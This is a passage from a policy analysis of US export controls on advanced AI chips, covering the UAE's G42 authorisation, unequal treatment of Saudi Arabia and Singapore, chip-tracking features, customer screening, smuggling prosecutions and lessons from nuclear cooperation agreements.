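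Any other company can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days, and BIS must tell the company within another five. That is faster than the 2025 average of 62 days for licences. But the Departments of Defense and Energy, which can review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role in the decision. BIS doesn't name any criteria for AI chips, though for STA it says it will consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" along with American security and foreign policy interests.

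#### The investment commitments

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Emirates reaffirmed their commitments under the May 2025 framework, including "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The press release does not specify whether investments are matched in dollars, chips or megawatts, or give a deadline. The unit matters because a company could match a new data centre in Abu Dhabi dollar for dollar by buying shares in an existing one in Ohio, which would add no computing power in the United States.

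The regulation doesn't mention the commitments either. If the Emirates stopped investing, suppliers could lawfully keep shipping to G42 until BIS changed the list or the authorisation expired. The investment terms are therefore political promises, and BIS can enforce them only by threatening to withdraw access to the chips.

The rule may also make some of the investments easier. Foreign buyers of certain American technology companies must notify the committee that screens foreign investment, and Morgan Lewis expects that eligibility for STA could remove some of these filings. Only the Emirati government seems to benefit, since G42 and Core42 cannot use STA.

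### How the November rule affects the Emirates

In July, Just Security warned that the change removed the limits on remote Chinese access to Emirati data centres, because those limits had been conditions in export licences. The criticism was fair at the time, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has since closed part of the gap with a control, introduced in November, that applies to data centres "wherever located". The July rule also states that approval does not override end-use controls. G42 can therefore receive 100,000 GB300s without a licence unless its supplier knows that G42 will provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to 200 GB300s, to Chinese companies.

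Below that threshold, G42 can rent chips to Chinese customers without asking BIS. Only people who have seen the 2025 conditions can tell whether they were stricter or looser on this point.

For companies that are not on the list, the November rule raises a technical question about the Emirati licence requirement. Baker McKenzie explains that BIS had kept this requirement in two ways. For the weaker chips in 3A090.b, it amended the regulation to name the Emirates. For the strongest chips, in 3A090.a, it only wrote in its explanation that it would keep enforcing there the worldwide requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded in November.

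BIS probably did not mean to exempt the strongest chips from licensing. The summary of the November rule describes its new requirements as additions to "the current license requirements". It would also be absurd if an unlisted Emirati company could buy GB300s without a licence but needed one for weaker chips. But the Emirates left D:4 in July, and the summary does not mention the country. An exporter with an unlisted customer therefore has to check the amended wording of section 742.6 rather than rely on the July explanation. A common baseline should put a requirement this important in the regulation from the start.

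### Saudi Arabia and Singapore

Until July 2026, the US government treated HUMAIN and G42 almost identically. Now G42's supplier can ship another 35,000 GB300s immediately, while HUMAIN's supplier must first apply for a licence.

BIS gave reasons for favouring the Emirates, and they can be divided by whether they have anything to do with the safety of the chips:

| Reason given for the July rule | Does it bear on diversion? | Could another government match it? |
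|---|---|---|
| A national system of trade controls | Yes | Yes, with new laws and enforcement |
| Cooperation with the BIS officer posted there | Yes | Yes, if BIS posts one |
| Status as a Major Defense Partner | Indirectly | Only if Washington grants it |
| Support in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran | No | Not after the event |
| More than $1 trillion invested in the United States | No | Only a few rich countries |

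Saudi Arabia could work on the first two. BIS has not said whether the country falls short on either, so a Saudi official seeking the same treatment for HUMAIN would not know whether to draft an export control law or offer more money. The last row also excludes most countries. Brazil, for example, may be able to protect 10,000 chips as well as the Emirates can, but it cannot invest as much.

Singapore's understanding with Washington, reached the day before the November rule took effect, is much smaller. The two governments announced no chip quantities, approved companies or investments. The Emirates bargained for access that they had lacked since 2023, whereas a deal for Singapore would restore access that BIS had just restricted, since most buyers there had needed no licence until the November rule.

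A published test would help Singapore more than the Emirates. Singapore has a large data-centre industry but has not publicly offered Washington anything comparable to what the Emirates have, so it would gain from a system in which good inspections and customer checks were enough to qualify. The Emirates have already obtained better terms than such a system would probably give them, at least until April.

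### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, sounds as if it might replace case-by-case deals. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages for a foreign market, which combine chips, servers, cloud services, AI models, security measures and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with finance and diplomacy.

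The programme does not change who needs a licence. If a group of American companies won support for a package in Riyadh, BIS could still refuse to license the chips, even though another part of Commerce had promoted the sale.

Selection might help a licence application, because officials who have endorsed a project have a reason to want it finished. An explicit link between selection and licensing would be better. Each package already has to include security measures, so Commerce could require those measures to meet the common baseline and let BIS use the same documents. Companies would not have to prove the same thing twice, and a package without an adequate tenant list would fail before anyone had promised it to a foreign government. Selection itself should not count as a security finding, because the programme exists to increase sales and its staff have no particular reason to look for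 front companies.

### What deals are good for, and what the Emirati deal cost

Chip security requires some things that only a government can provide. G42 can let an American inspector into its facilities, but it cannot prosecute a smuggler in Dubai or hand over customs records. BIS says it works closely with the Emirati authorities to keep procurement networks from using the country's ports. A general American regulation cannot oblige those authorities to help, and a government is more likely to help if it gets something in return.

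Deals can also put conditions on a whole company. If G42 really came under American control, US authorities could investigate its headquarters as easily as Microsoft's, and even Just Security accepts that this would improve oversight. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argues that the upgrade will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary on it inaccurate. His company is one of the main beneficiaries, but his argument could still be right.

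The Middle East Institute makes the commercial case that American cloud companies could serve Asia and Africa from secure sites in the Gulf, and that countries building on American chips would have less reason to buy Chinese ones. Two Just Security contributors estimated that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the Emirates before the war with Iran, slightly less than the two years it took in the United States.

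The war has weakened this argument. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain, and by July 2026 Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline for more than four months. The same analysts expect returns in the Emirates to fall below those in the United States with a six-month delay, 10 per cent higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and annual war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment. None of the criteria for buyers, tenants or server rooms addresses missiles. To avoid concentrating AI infrastructure within range of Iran, Washington would need a separate limit on how much goes there.

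Just Security's main objection to the deal is that the United States got little for it. It writes that the Emirates appear to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on their relations with China or Russia. The 2025 requirements are secret, however, so the Emirates may have made other promises privately. BIS refers to an Emirati commitment to prevent diversion but doesn't say what it consists of. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the United States drove a hard bargain or a very soft one.

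The Emirates' favorable treatment could also have a worse explanation, which is that financial ties to the president's family influenced the decisions. MGX used a cryptocurrency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to the CNBC story reposted in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The approvals of November 2025 came after the Emirates' national security adviser had bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Senator Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule.

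None of this proves that the investments won approval for the chip sales. But the administration has not published a test that G42 passed and others could take, so it can't point to one to answer the suspicion. Published criteria would have protected the public and the officials who approved the sales, and would probably protect the Emirates too. According to Just Security, the upgrade may not survive a change of leadership in Washington, and a company that had passed a published test would be harder to remove from the list than one that seemed to owe its place to friends of the president.

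The deal did little to reduce the licensing backlog. BIS expects the whole rule, including its provisions on drones and satellites, to reduce applications by about 50 a year, out of the roughly 30,000 it handles.

### Three ways to combine them

Suppose the authorisation lapses and in May 2027 G42 asks for 100,000 GB300s, the number it once wanted each year. Their combined TPP is 6 billion. Under the illustrative common table, an order of this size needs a passed security audit, a tenant list and the host government's consent to inspections, and BIS then reviews it case by case. A deal between the two governments could relate to these requirements in three ways.

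| | Baseline as a floor | Deal as a route to easier treatment | Deal as a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the deal could waive | Nothing | The case-by-case review | Anything, including the audit |
| What outsiders would see | The minimum conditions and whether G42 met them | The commitments a government must make, and BIS's finding on each | What the two governments choose to announce |
| What Saudi Arabia would probably demand | Cheaper extra terms | The same test | The same deal or a better one |

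If the baseline is a floor, negotiators can add conditions but cannot remove any. Washington could still ask for matching investments or American ownership of G42, but it could not drop the requirement for a tenant list in exchange for more investment. American negotiators would also be somewhat protected from pressure on their own side, since the White House could not trade away an inspection to close a deal before a presidential visit.

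The Emirates would not agree to extra conditions if passing the audit entitled G42 to its chips. Under the illustrative table, BIS can still refuse orders above 1 billion TPP after a buyer passes, so a deal could settle how many chips the country may expect from orders of that size, and how quickly. The extra conditions should not apply to smaller orders, so that a hospital in Abu Dhabi that wants 64 chips does not have to wait for its government to invest in the United States.

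Some fragmentation would remain, since HUMAIN and G42 might pass the same audit but have to commit to different amounts of investment. But both companies' data centres would have met the same security requirements, and Congress could check that without seeing the rest of either deal.

**If a deal is a route to easier treatment**, the government earns something for its companies by accepting published commitments. The assurances in the AI Diffusion Rule worked a little like this, since they could double a country's cap, and Washington's nuclear cooperation agreements also make trade depend on commitments by the other government. For chips, the list might require a government to:

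- admit American inspectors within two days of a request
- punish diversion under its own law, and show cases in which it has done so
- share customs records for AI servers with BIS
- allow data centres to give BIS the names of their tenants.

If the Emirates met all four criteria, G42's order could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of approval. G42 would still need the audit, because an honest customs service does not stop an employee from secretly selling chips.

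Under this model, Saudi Arabia would ask to be judged by the same criteria, and Washington could hardly object. That equal treatment is attractive, but it would limit US leverage. If the Saudis met the criteria, the United States would have to ease their terms even in a year when it wanted to put pressure on Riyadh over oil. Officials might respond by writing criteria that only a preferred partner could meet. In 2024, for example, requiring Major Defense Partner status would have excluded every country except India and the United Arab Emirates. Withdrawing the easier terms would also be awkward, because BIS would have to announce that a friendly government had failed to meet the criteria.

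**If a deal replaces the baseline**, the two governments write their own terms. The July rule comes close to this for G42, which faces no published audit requirement, quantity limit or tenant list, but the end-use controls still apply, including the November threshold for Chinese customers.

This model lets negotiators move quickly and bargain over several subjects at once, as they did when they combined chips with drones and satellites. The private terms can also be stricter than any general rule. The Middle East Institute hopes the Gulf approvals will become a "plug-and-play" framework for East Africa and South Asia, but other countries can't copy terms they are not allowed to read. They can only ask for the same result, as Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to do. Each new deal would then give the next government a starting point for bargaining, and a company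 with data centres in five countries could face five sets of security terms.

The models can be combined by applying a different one to each subject. Security conditions work best as a floor, because the damage from a stolen chip doesn't depend on how much its owner's government has invested in the United States. Cooperation between governments suits the published route, because it makes inspections easier and any government can offer it. Investment, ownership and military ties could stay in private deals if they affect only the largest orders. The United Arab Emirates would lose little under this scheme if G42's controls are as good as the company says, but it would have to let someone verify them.

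BIS has to decide by 6 April 2027 in any case whether to extend G42's authorisation. Simply extending it would give Saudi Arabia another reason to ask for a list of its own. BIS could instead let the authorisation lapse and publish the requirements that G42 has to meet to get it back, leaving out any details that would help a thief. HUMAIN could then apply immediately on the same terms.

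## Obstacles to common criteria across chip makers and cloud companies

If BIS published the same terms for G42 and HUMAIN, both would still depend on other companies for much of the proof that they met those terms, because no single company can follow a chip from the factory to its user. The companies along the way also differ in size, nationality and products, so a requirement that one company can easily meet may shut another out of the market.

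### From the designer to the tenant

Suppose Nvidia designs a GB300 and TSMC makes it. A server maker builds it into a rack, a distributor sells the rack to a data centre in Malaysia, and the data centre rents it to an AI developer.

| Company | What it usually knows | What it can do after the sale | Main liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its direct buyers, often server makers or large cloud companies | Refuse new orders, support and software updates | Its own exports, and sales to buyers it has reason to distrust |
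| Factory | The designer | Stop production | Shipping a controlled chip without a required licence |
| Server maker | The buyer and the delivery address | Refuse repairs and further orders | Its own exports |
| Distributor | Who placed the order | Refuse further sales | Reexports and transfers |
| Data-centre operator | The tenants, their bills and how many chips they use | Cut off a tenant | Transfers, and changes of use after delivery |
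| Tenant | What it runs on the chips | Change or stop the program | Using chips that it knows somebody exported illegally |

The tenant's liability comes from General Prohibition 10, which, according to Morgan Lewis, forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service an item if they know that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A bank that lends against a data centre's customer contracts could therefore break the rule without handling a chip. This matters in South-East Asia, where data centres have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023 (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*).

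A cloud tenant knows the most about how it uses the chips, but it is often the hardest party to punish, especially if it is in Beijing. Regulators can easily enforce rules against the chip designer, though the designer may never learn who the tenant is.

A criminal case against people connected with the server maker Supermicro shows the risk that chips will be diverted between the chip maker and the final buyer. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs in servers to China. Fortune (2026) reported that Liaw and two others, the company's general manager in Taiwan and a "fixer" named Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly used a South-East Asian company as a front and stored thousands of replica servers in a warehouse to deceive government auditors. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super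 Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors have not accused the company itself.

If the allegations are true, Nvidia could not have prevented the scheme by vetting its direct customer, Supermicro, because Supermicro was legitimate. An auditor who only counted servers would also have missed the scheme, but one who required the machines to be switched on would have noticed, because a replica cannot answer a ping-based location check.

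Prosecutors brought a second case within two weeks, alleging that two Americans and a Hong Kong national had conspired to send servers with Nvidia GPUs to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. This suggests that Nvidia's screening worked, but a buyer it rejects can still approach a server maker or a reseller.

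Ownership arrangements in South-East Asian data centres add another difficulty. Garcia Herrero finds that 84 per cent of the region's capacity is colocation, where customers rent space in a building owned by someone else. A customer may bring its own servers and rent them to another company, in which case the landlord, server owner and final tenant are all different. The November 2026 rule requires the data centre's owner or operator, "or other party making the transfer", to get a licence for a change of use, so each company could believe that another should apply.

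A common standard could fix this by making one company responsible for reporting at each step. Sellers would file the resale notices that Grunewald and Fist propose, and whoever rents out the chips would report their customers. If BIS held the whole record, it would not have to ask Nvidia for old sales records after something had gone wrong, as it did in the Megaspeed case.

### Chips with different security features

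A rule that requires a particular security feature favours the company that already has it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that Nvidia's H100 contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, network traffic and power. These could in principle help show what a customer does with the chip. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who can get into the firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence against a dishonest operator. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country its chips were in.

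Google has mostly rented out its own AI chips, called TPUs, in data centres that it runs, so it can use its own records to prove where a TPU is. AMD and smaller designers sell chips that leave their control, as Nvidia does, but have less money to develop and test security features. If BIS accepted only Nvidia's method, those designers could lose export sales even when the buyer has excellent security. If it accepted only the records of a company that runs its own data centres, Google would be the only one of these companies to qualify.

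The remedy is to specify what a company must prove and let it choose the method. For example, BIS could require monthly evidence that at least 99 per cent of a site's chips are still there. Nvidia could use timed signals, Google could submit its inventory to an auditor, and a small designer could pay for inspections until its chips supported timed signals.

#### Conditional controls

Requiring features that don't exist yet would be harder. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga, of the American think tank Institute for Progress, proposes rewarding companies that build them. BIS would restrict ordinary chips more tightly and keep the older, looser limit for chips with approved security features.

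The draft would amend the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. In less trusted countries, each buyer's annual allowance without a licence would fall from 26.9 million TPP to 3.2 million, or from about 1,700 H100s to 200. A buyer that chose certified chips would keep the larger allowance. To have a chip model certified, the exporter would have to show that the chip has at least one of two features:

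- BIS and the exporter can check regularly, for instance every month, that it has not moved to a forbidden destination
- it becomes much less useful for restricted purposes, especially if somebody moves it to such a destination.

Removing either feature would have to be difficult and expensive. Exporters would have to report successful tampering immediately, and BIS could withdraw the certificate.

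Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if a company protected it with strong encryption. The large American cloud companies now offer storage that meets the standard and advertise the fact.

The proposal suits BIS, which has too few staff, because chip companies would pay for the tests and BIS would approve each chip model once instead of approving each shipment. It also poses little security risk, since certified chips would face the same limit as before and uncertified chips would face a tighter one.

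The lower cap would slow smugglers but might not stop them. To collect 17,000 H100s in a year, a smuggler would need 85 shell companies instead of 10. Burga says a shell can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, 85 shells would cost $425,000, while the chips would be worth about $425 million at the price Burga uses. Most of the protection would have to come from officials noticing that 85 new companies had each ordered exactly 200 chips.

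The timetable also looks optimistic for anything beyond location checks. Burga would let companies apply 10 months after publication with features that make a chip less useful. Ansari ranks enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms. It cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. A company could still qualify with location checks alone, for which Burga would accept applications after 60 days.

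A chip would have to be secure enough "to the satisfaction of" BIS and its partner agencies. Burga defends this discretion because nobody can write exact specifications for features that don't exist. But a small designer would have to spend money on a feature without knowing whether BIS would accept it. Burga would fast-track mechanisms that BIS had already approved on another chip, which would help small designers if the first company to win approval licensed its design to rivals at a fair price.

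The AI Diffusion Rule is gone, so the draft text would have to be added to a different rule, such as the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The first four were already on Burga's list of less trusted destinations. BIS could presume approval for certified chips in all five countries, regardless of who owned the data centre. A Japanese operator in Malaysia could then get faster treatment by buying safer equipment.

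### Customer records that do not match

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked about customers in at least three different ways. Under its May 2025 guidance, it is a warning sign if a company that rents out computing power cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips requires the recipient to screen its remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. In the November rule, BIS expects checks on any direct or indirect ownership by people in D:5 countries or Macau.

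The same tenant can get a different result under each test. A Singaporean developer with a small Chinese shareholder raises no concern under the May 2025 question and probably passes the January screening, but the November rule leaves the operator to decide how to treat the stake.

A shared form would solve the simpler half of the problem. It could record each tenant's legal name, registration number, headquarters, ultimate parent, number of chips, contract dates, and owners with stakes above a percentage that BIS would have to set. Suppliers would also have to accept the form, so that an operator buying from Nvidia, AMD and a server maker did not have to fill out three questionnaires.

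Morgan Lewis warns against relying too much on such forms. In recent cases, standard clauses and signed declarations did not protect companies that had ignored other warning signs. A shared form should therefore include space for evidence, such as a company register entry or a recent bill.

#### Pooling the records

Even perfect forms cover only the customers of one operator. Ansari calls customer checks technically straightforward for a single provider but hard to coordinate, because a customer that one provider refuses can split its work among several others.

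The operators could detect this by exchanging customer lists, but they are competitors. A rival could use a list of tenants, quantities and contract dates to decide whom to approach and when. Competition authorities generally distrust such exchanges, and an agreement among operators to refuse a named customer could look like a boycott. Tenants' contracts may also forbid disclosure.

Sending the lists to BIS alone would avoid most of these problems. BIS would tell an operator only that a customer needs a licence. The operator would still learn that the customer rents elsewhere, but not from whom or how much. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers track a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

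Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering under set conditions. Where cloud companies need to talk to each other, Congress could give them similar protection for sharing information about suspected chip diversion, but not about prices. A foreign operator would still need permission under its own country's law.

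### Fixed costs

When a large company's compliance comes into question, it can pay for an investigation that a data centre with 20 employees could not afford. The investigation by Supermicro's independent directors, for example, uses the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consulting firm AlixPartners, working with the company's auditor.

Routine checks can also be a heavier burden for small sites than for large ones. Suppose an audit, a screening system and a compliance officer cost $600,000 a year at a site of any size. For a site with 760 H100s, worth about $19 million at $25,000 each, that would be 3.2 per cent of the value of its chips every year, compared with 0.05 per cent for a site with 50,000. Actual costs rise somewhat with size, but many of the tasks are the same. An auditor who samples 60 chips to look for large losses does about as much work at either site, and both sites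 need somebody who understands the EAR.

BIS already adjusts its expectations to size, but its measures of size are inconsistent. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS asks suppliers to look harder at data centres with more than 10 megawatts for advanced chips. Ten megawatts would power about 4,700 GB300s, or 283 million TPP, at SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.12 kilowatts per chip. The November threshold for remote access is 12 million TPP, less than a twentieth of that amount. A small operator could reasonably conclude from the guidance that it was too small to interest BIS, and then break the November rule.

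The two thresholds have different purposes, but a common standard should list them in one table with the duties that apply at each size. BIS could also provide a free screening tool and let an operator use one audit for every supplier. Small operators should still have to know who their tenants are, because a smuggler could use ten small sites instead of one large one.

### The advantage of an American headquarters

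In the five higher-risk countries, American-owned buyers do not need a licence if their suppliers file reports. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of live capacity in the four South-East Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants, and the share could reach 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Garcia Herrero also reports that Bridge and DayOne, the two largest operators with Chinese links, hold 35 per cent of the ten largest operators' capacity. If Chinese tenants leave, American cloud companies could fill the empty space without waiting for a BIS licence.

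The exclusion may also affect the price of the buildings. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and are considering selling all four. An operator that buys its own chips and has an American parent can probably use the exclusion. If a Japanese company bought it, the operator would need licences for its next chips, even though its staff, locks and tenants would be the same. An American bidder could therefore afford to pay more.

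SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled in the weeks after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The total combines lost contracts with ones that may go ahead after BIS grants a licence. It also doesn't show how much of the business American companies will pick up.

The rules also treat chip designers differently depending on their location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a presumption that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips. The November rule removes some of the options for overcoming that presumption for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the affected options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.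 A Malaysian start-up with an advanced chip for cars may therefore find it harder than a German one to prove to TSMC that its chip is not a controlled AI chip.

BIS has good reason to worry about unknown chip designers, since Huawei used a front company to order chips from TSMC. A published test of ownership and product type, with a deadline for BIS to answer, would address that worry better than a test based on location.

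BIS could let foreign data centre operators give US authorities the same leverage over them that the authorities have over American operators. A Japanese operator, for example, could appoint an American subsidiary to answer for violations, agree to inspections at short notice and deposit money that it would lose if chips disappeared. The AI Diffusion Rule set a precedent by letting firms from partner countries apply for its worldwide authorisation. This approach would remove an advantage that American companies have over their foreign rivals without weakening US security.

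### What the companies asked for

Nvidia opposed the AI Diffusion Rule's caps, and its trade association resisted mandatory tracking. In August 2025 Nvidia also rejected proposals to put kill switches or backdoors in its chips. These positions suit Nvidia commercially, because it earns more by selling more chips and might lose customers who feared remote control. Still, the argument that such controls would make chips less secure is sound for kill switches, which an attacker could misuse, but weaker for simple location checks.

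Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the government should drop the quantity caps but keep security standards for data centres. Microsoft rents out chips in many countries, so the caps limited its growth directly. It also has the staff to meet demanding standards, and meeting them would be more expensive for its smaller competitors.

Anthropic asked in April 2025 for tighter limits on chip purchases without a licence, more money for enforcement and better access for countries with secure data centres. It competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, so lower exports would cost it little and might leave more chips for it to buy. Nvidia dismissed the smuggling stories that Anthropic cited as "tall tales". The later guilty plea in the Supermicro case supports Anthropic on smuggling, but does not show how low the limit on purchases without a licence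 should be.

Each company asked for rules that would cost its competitors or suppliers more than they would cost the company itself. The requests may still be right, but officials would learn more by asking each company about the criterion it would find most expensive. For Nvidia, that might be mandatory location checks, and for Microsoft, audits at sites that are now exempt. BIS can ask in the current consultation, which is open until January.

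### Huawei and China's own controls

Companies that oppose strict criteria often warn that buyers will turn to Huawei. Whether buyers can do so depends on how many chips Huawei can spare. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. There is also little sign that Huawei exported many chips in the year before the November rule. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later.

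Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55 to 75 per cent below that of the H100. On that comparison, a buyer would need roughly 1,700 to 3,000 of these chips to replace the 758 H100s that make up 12 million TPP. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has limited capacity, and designers of AI chips compete for it with makers of phone and car chips.

The November rule may reduce Huawei's exports further in the short term. Garcia Herrero cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Chinese companies rent 23 per cent of their computing power abroad in 2026, and says two-thirds of that overseas demand is in South-East Asia. If these companies lose access to overseas data centres, they will want more of Huawei's chips at home, leaving fewer to export. Over several years the rule could instead increase exports, because higher demand gives Huawei and SMIC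 a reason to build more capacity.

BIS warned in 2025 that using advanced Chinese chips could violate American export controls, so foreign buyers of Huawei's chips would still face some legal risk. A Malaysian operator that installed Ascend chips beside its Nvidia ones would risk penalties and the loss of future Nvidia deliveries. However, BIS cannot easily detect such use, and Huawei has no reason to send BIS serial numbers or tenant lists.

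China is also preparing its own criteria. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry publishes a final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

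A Chinese developer that wanted to run a restricted model on 300 GB300s in Malaysia could need an American licence for the chips and a Chinese one for the model. BIS would want to know who owned the developer and what it planned to run. Morgan Lewis notes that customers in China may not be able to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. It suggests that each side promise only to give the other accurate information for the other's own compliance. The data centre could then apply for its licence without asking the customer to acknowledge the US controls.

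## What nuclear, arms and computer controls show about common criteria

American and Chinese officials are writing separate criteria that may soon apply to the same data centre in Malaysia. Governments have used shared criteria for other sensitive goods for decades. The results have been mixed and depended partly on who made the final decision. The US president negotiates each nuclear cooperation agreement under one law. Each European Union government decides on its own arms exports under a common text. In the 1990s the US Commerce Department applied a single set of thresholds to computer exports worldwide.

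### Nuclear cooperation agreements

American companies can export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have a cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets nine conditions for these agreements (Arms Control Association, 2026). The partner must protect what it receives, never use it for weapons or other military purposes, and keep it permanently under safeguards. Safeguards are the records and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material. A partner without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The United States can demand its goods back if such a partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement.

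The partner also needs American consent to pass the goods on, to hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and to enrich or reprocess the material. Enrichment and reprocessing can produce both reactor fuel and the explosive material for a bomb. The ninth condition extends the others to material the partner produces and facilities it builds with American help.

The president can exempt an agreement from any of these conditions, but then Congress has to approve it by a joint resolution. An agreement without exemptions takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. India needed an exemption because it has nuclear weapons and had not accepted full safeguards, and Congress passed a special law for it in 2006.

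#### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Section 123 does not require a country to give up enrichment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) notes. The United Arab Emirates still did so in a 2009 agreement that American officials came to call the "gold standard". Talks with Saudi Arabia then stalled for more than a decade. The United States wanted the kingdom to make the same promise and to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities. The Trump administration dropped both demands and signed an agreement in July 2026. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicts that the agreement will enter into force in December.

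| | Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the nine conditions | None | None |
| Enrichment | The United States may end cooperation if the Emirates enrich uranium | Possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol | Extra IAEA inspections, but only at sites used for cooperation with the United States |

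The two agreements therefore meet the same legal minimum but differ on the questions that worried Congress most. How long each condition survived seems to depend on how hard it was for the president to drop it. The nine conditions all survived, and dropping one would have required a vote of approval in Congress. Congress also tried to require the Additional Protocol in a 2019 law, but the president could waive that requirement by sending Congress a report, and did so in November 2025. The ban on enrichment was only a policy, so the president could drop it without a vote or a report. This is a small sample, and the Indian case shows that Congress may approve an exemption when a president wants one badly enough.

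The Saudi terms could also affect the Emirates. The Emirates' agreement promises them terms "no less favorable" than those of other countries in the Middle East, and they can ask for talks about amending it. A similar clause in a chip deal would let Saudi Arabia ask for the same terms as G42.

Some of the Saudi terms are secret. The administration gave Congress two confidential letters about how the agreement will work, and the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, thinks they probably contain details about enrichment. President Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement does not mention the accords. Both governments still negotiated in private despite the published minimum, but outsiders can read the main text and compare it with the law.

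Supporters argue that the agreement grants no right to enrich uranium and gives Washington leverage over a programme that Saudi Arabia may pursue anyway (*US-Saudi 123 Agreement Is Good for Energy Security, Nonproliferation, and Nuclear Safety*, The Daily Signal). This argument, like the warning that chip buyers refused by the United States will turn to Huawei, depends on whether another country or company is ready to sell to the buyer instead. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology so far.

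#### What a chip agreement could copy

Several of the nine conditions would suit chips with little change, including physical security, a ban on military use and consent before resale. The rule on exemptions may be the most useful part. Under a similar rule for chips, the president could waive a security audit for a favoured country only if Congress voted for the waiver. Congress held no such vote before the July 2026 rule that freed G42 from needing licences.

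Saudi Arabia has also agreed to let IAEA inspectors into the covered nuclear sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. The same government would find it hard to argue that two days' notice is too little for a data centre. The administration's assessment of the nuclear agreement found that the kingdom "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". That may be one reason HUMAIN still needs licences, since BIS cited the Emirates' trade controls when it exempted G42.

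The right to demand goods back would be less useful for chips, because a country that returned 10,000 GPUs could keep the models it had trained on them. Chip orders also need faster review. The Saudi agreement went to Congress on 24 August and is to last 30 years. A review of about four months is acceptable for a framework between governments, but not for each order of chips, which are out of date within a few years.

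Chips should be easier to trace than uranium. A country can mine its own uranium and enrich it at a hidden site, which is why the Additional Protocol matters. Advanced AI chips come from a few factories, so inspectors can start with a complete list of serial numbers and look for any that are missing. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), each sensitive item on the international nuclear trade list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

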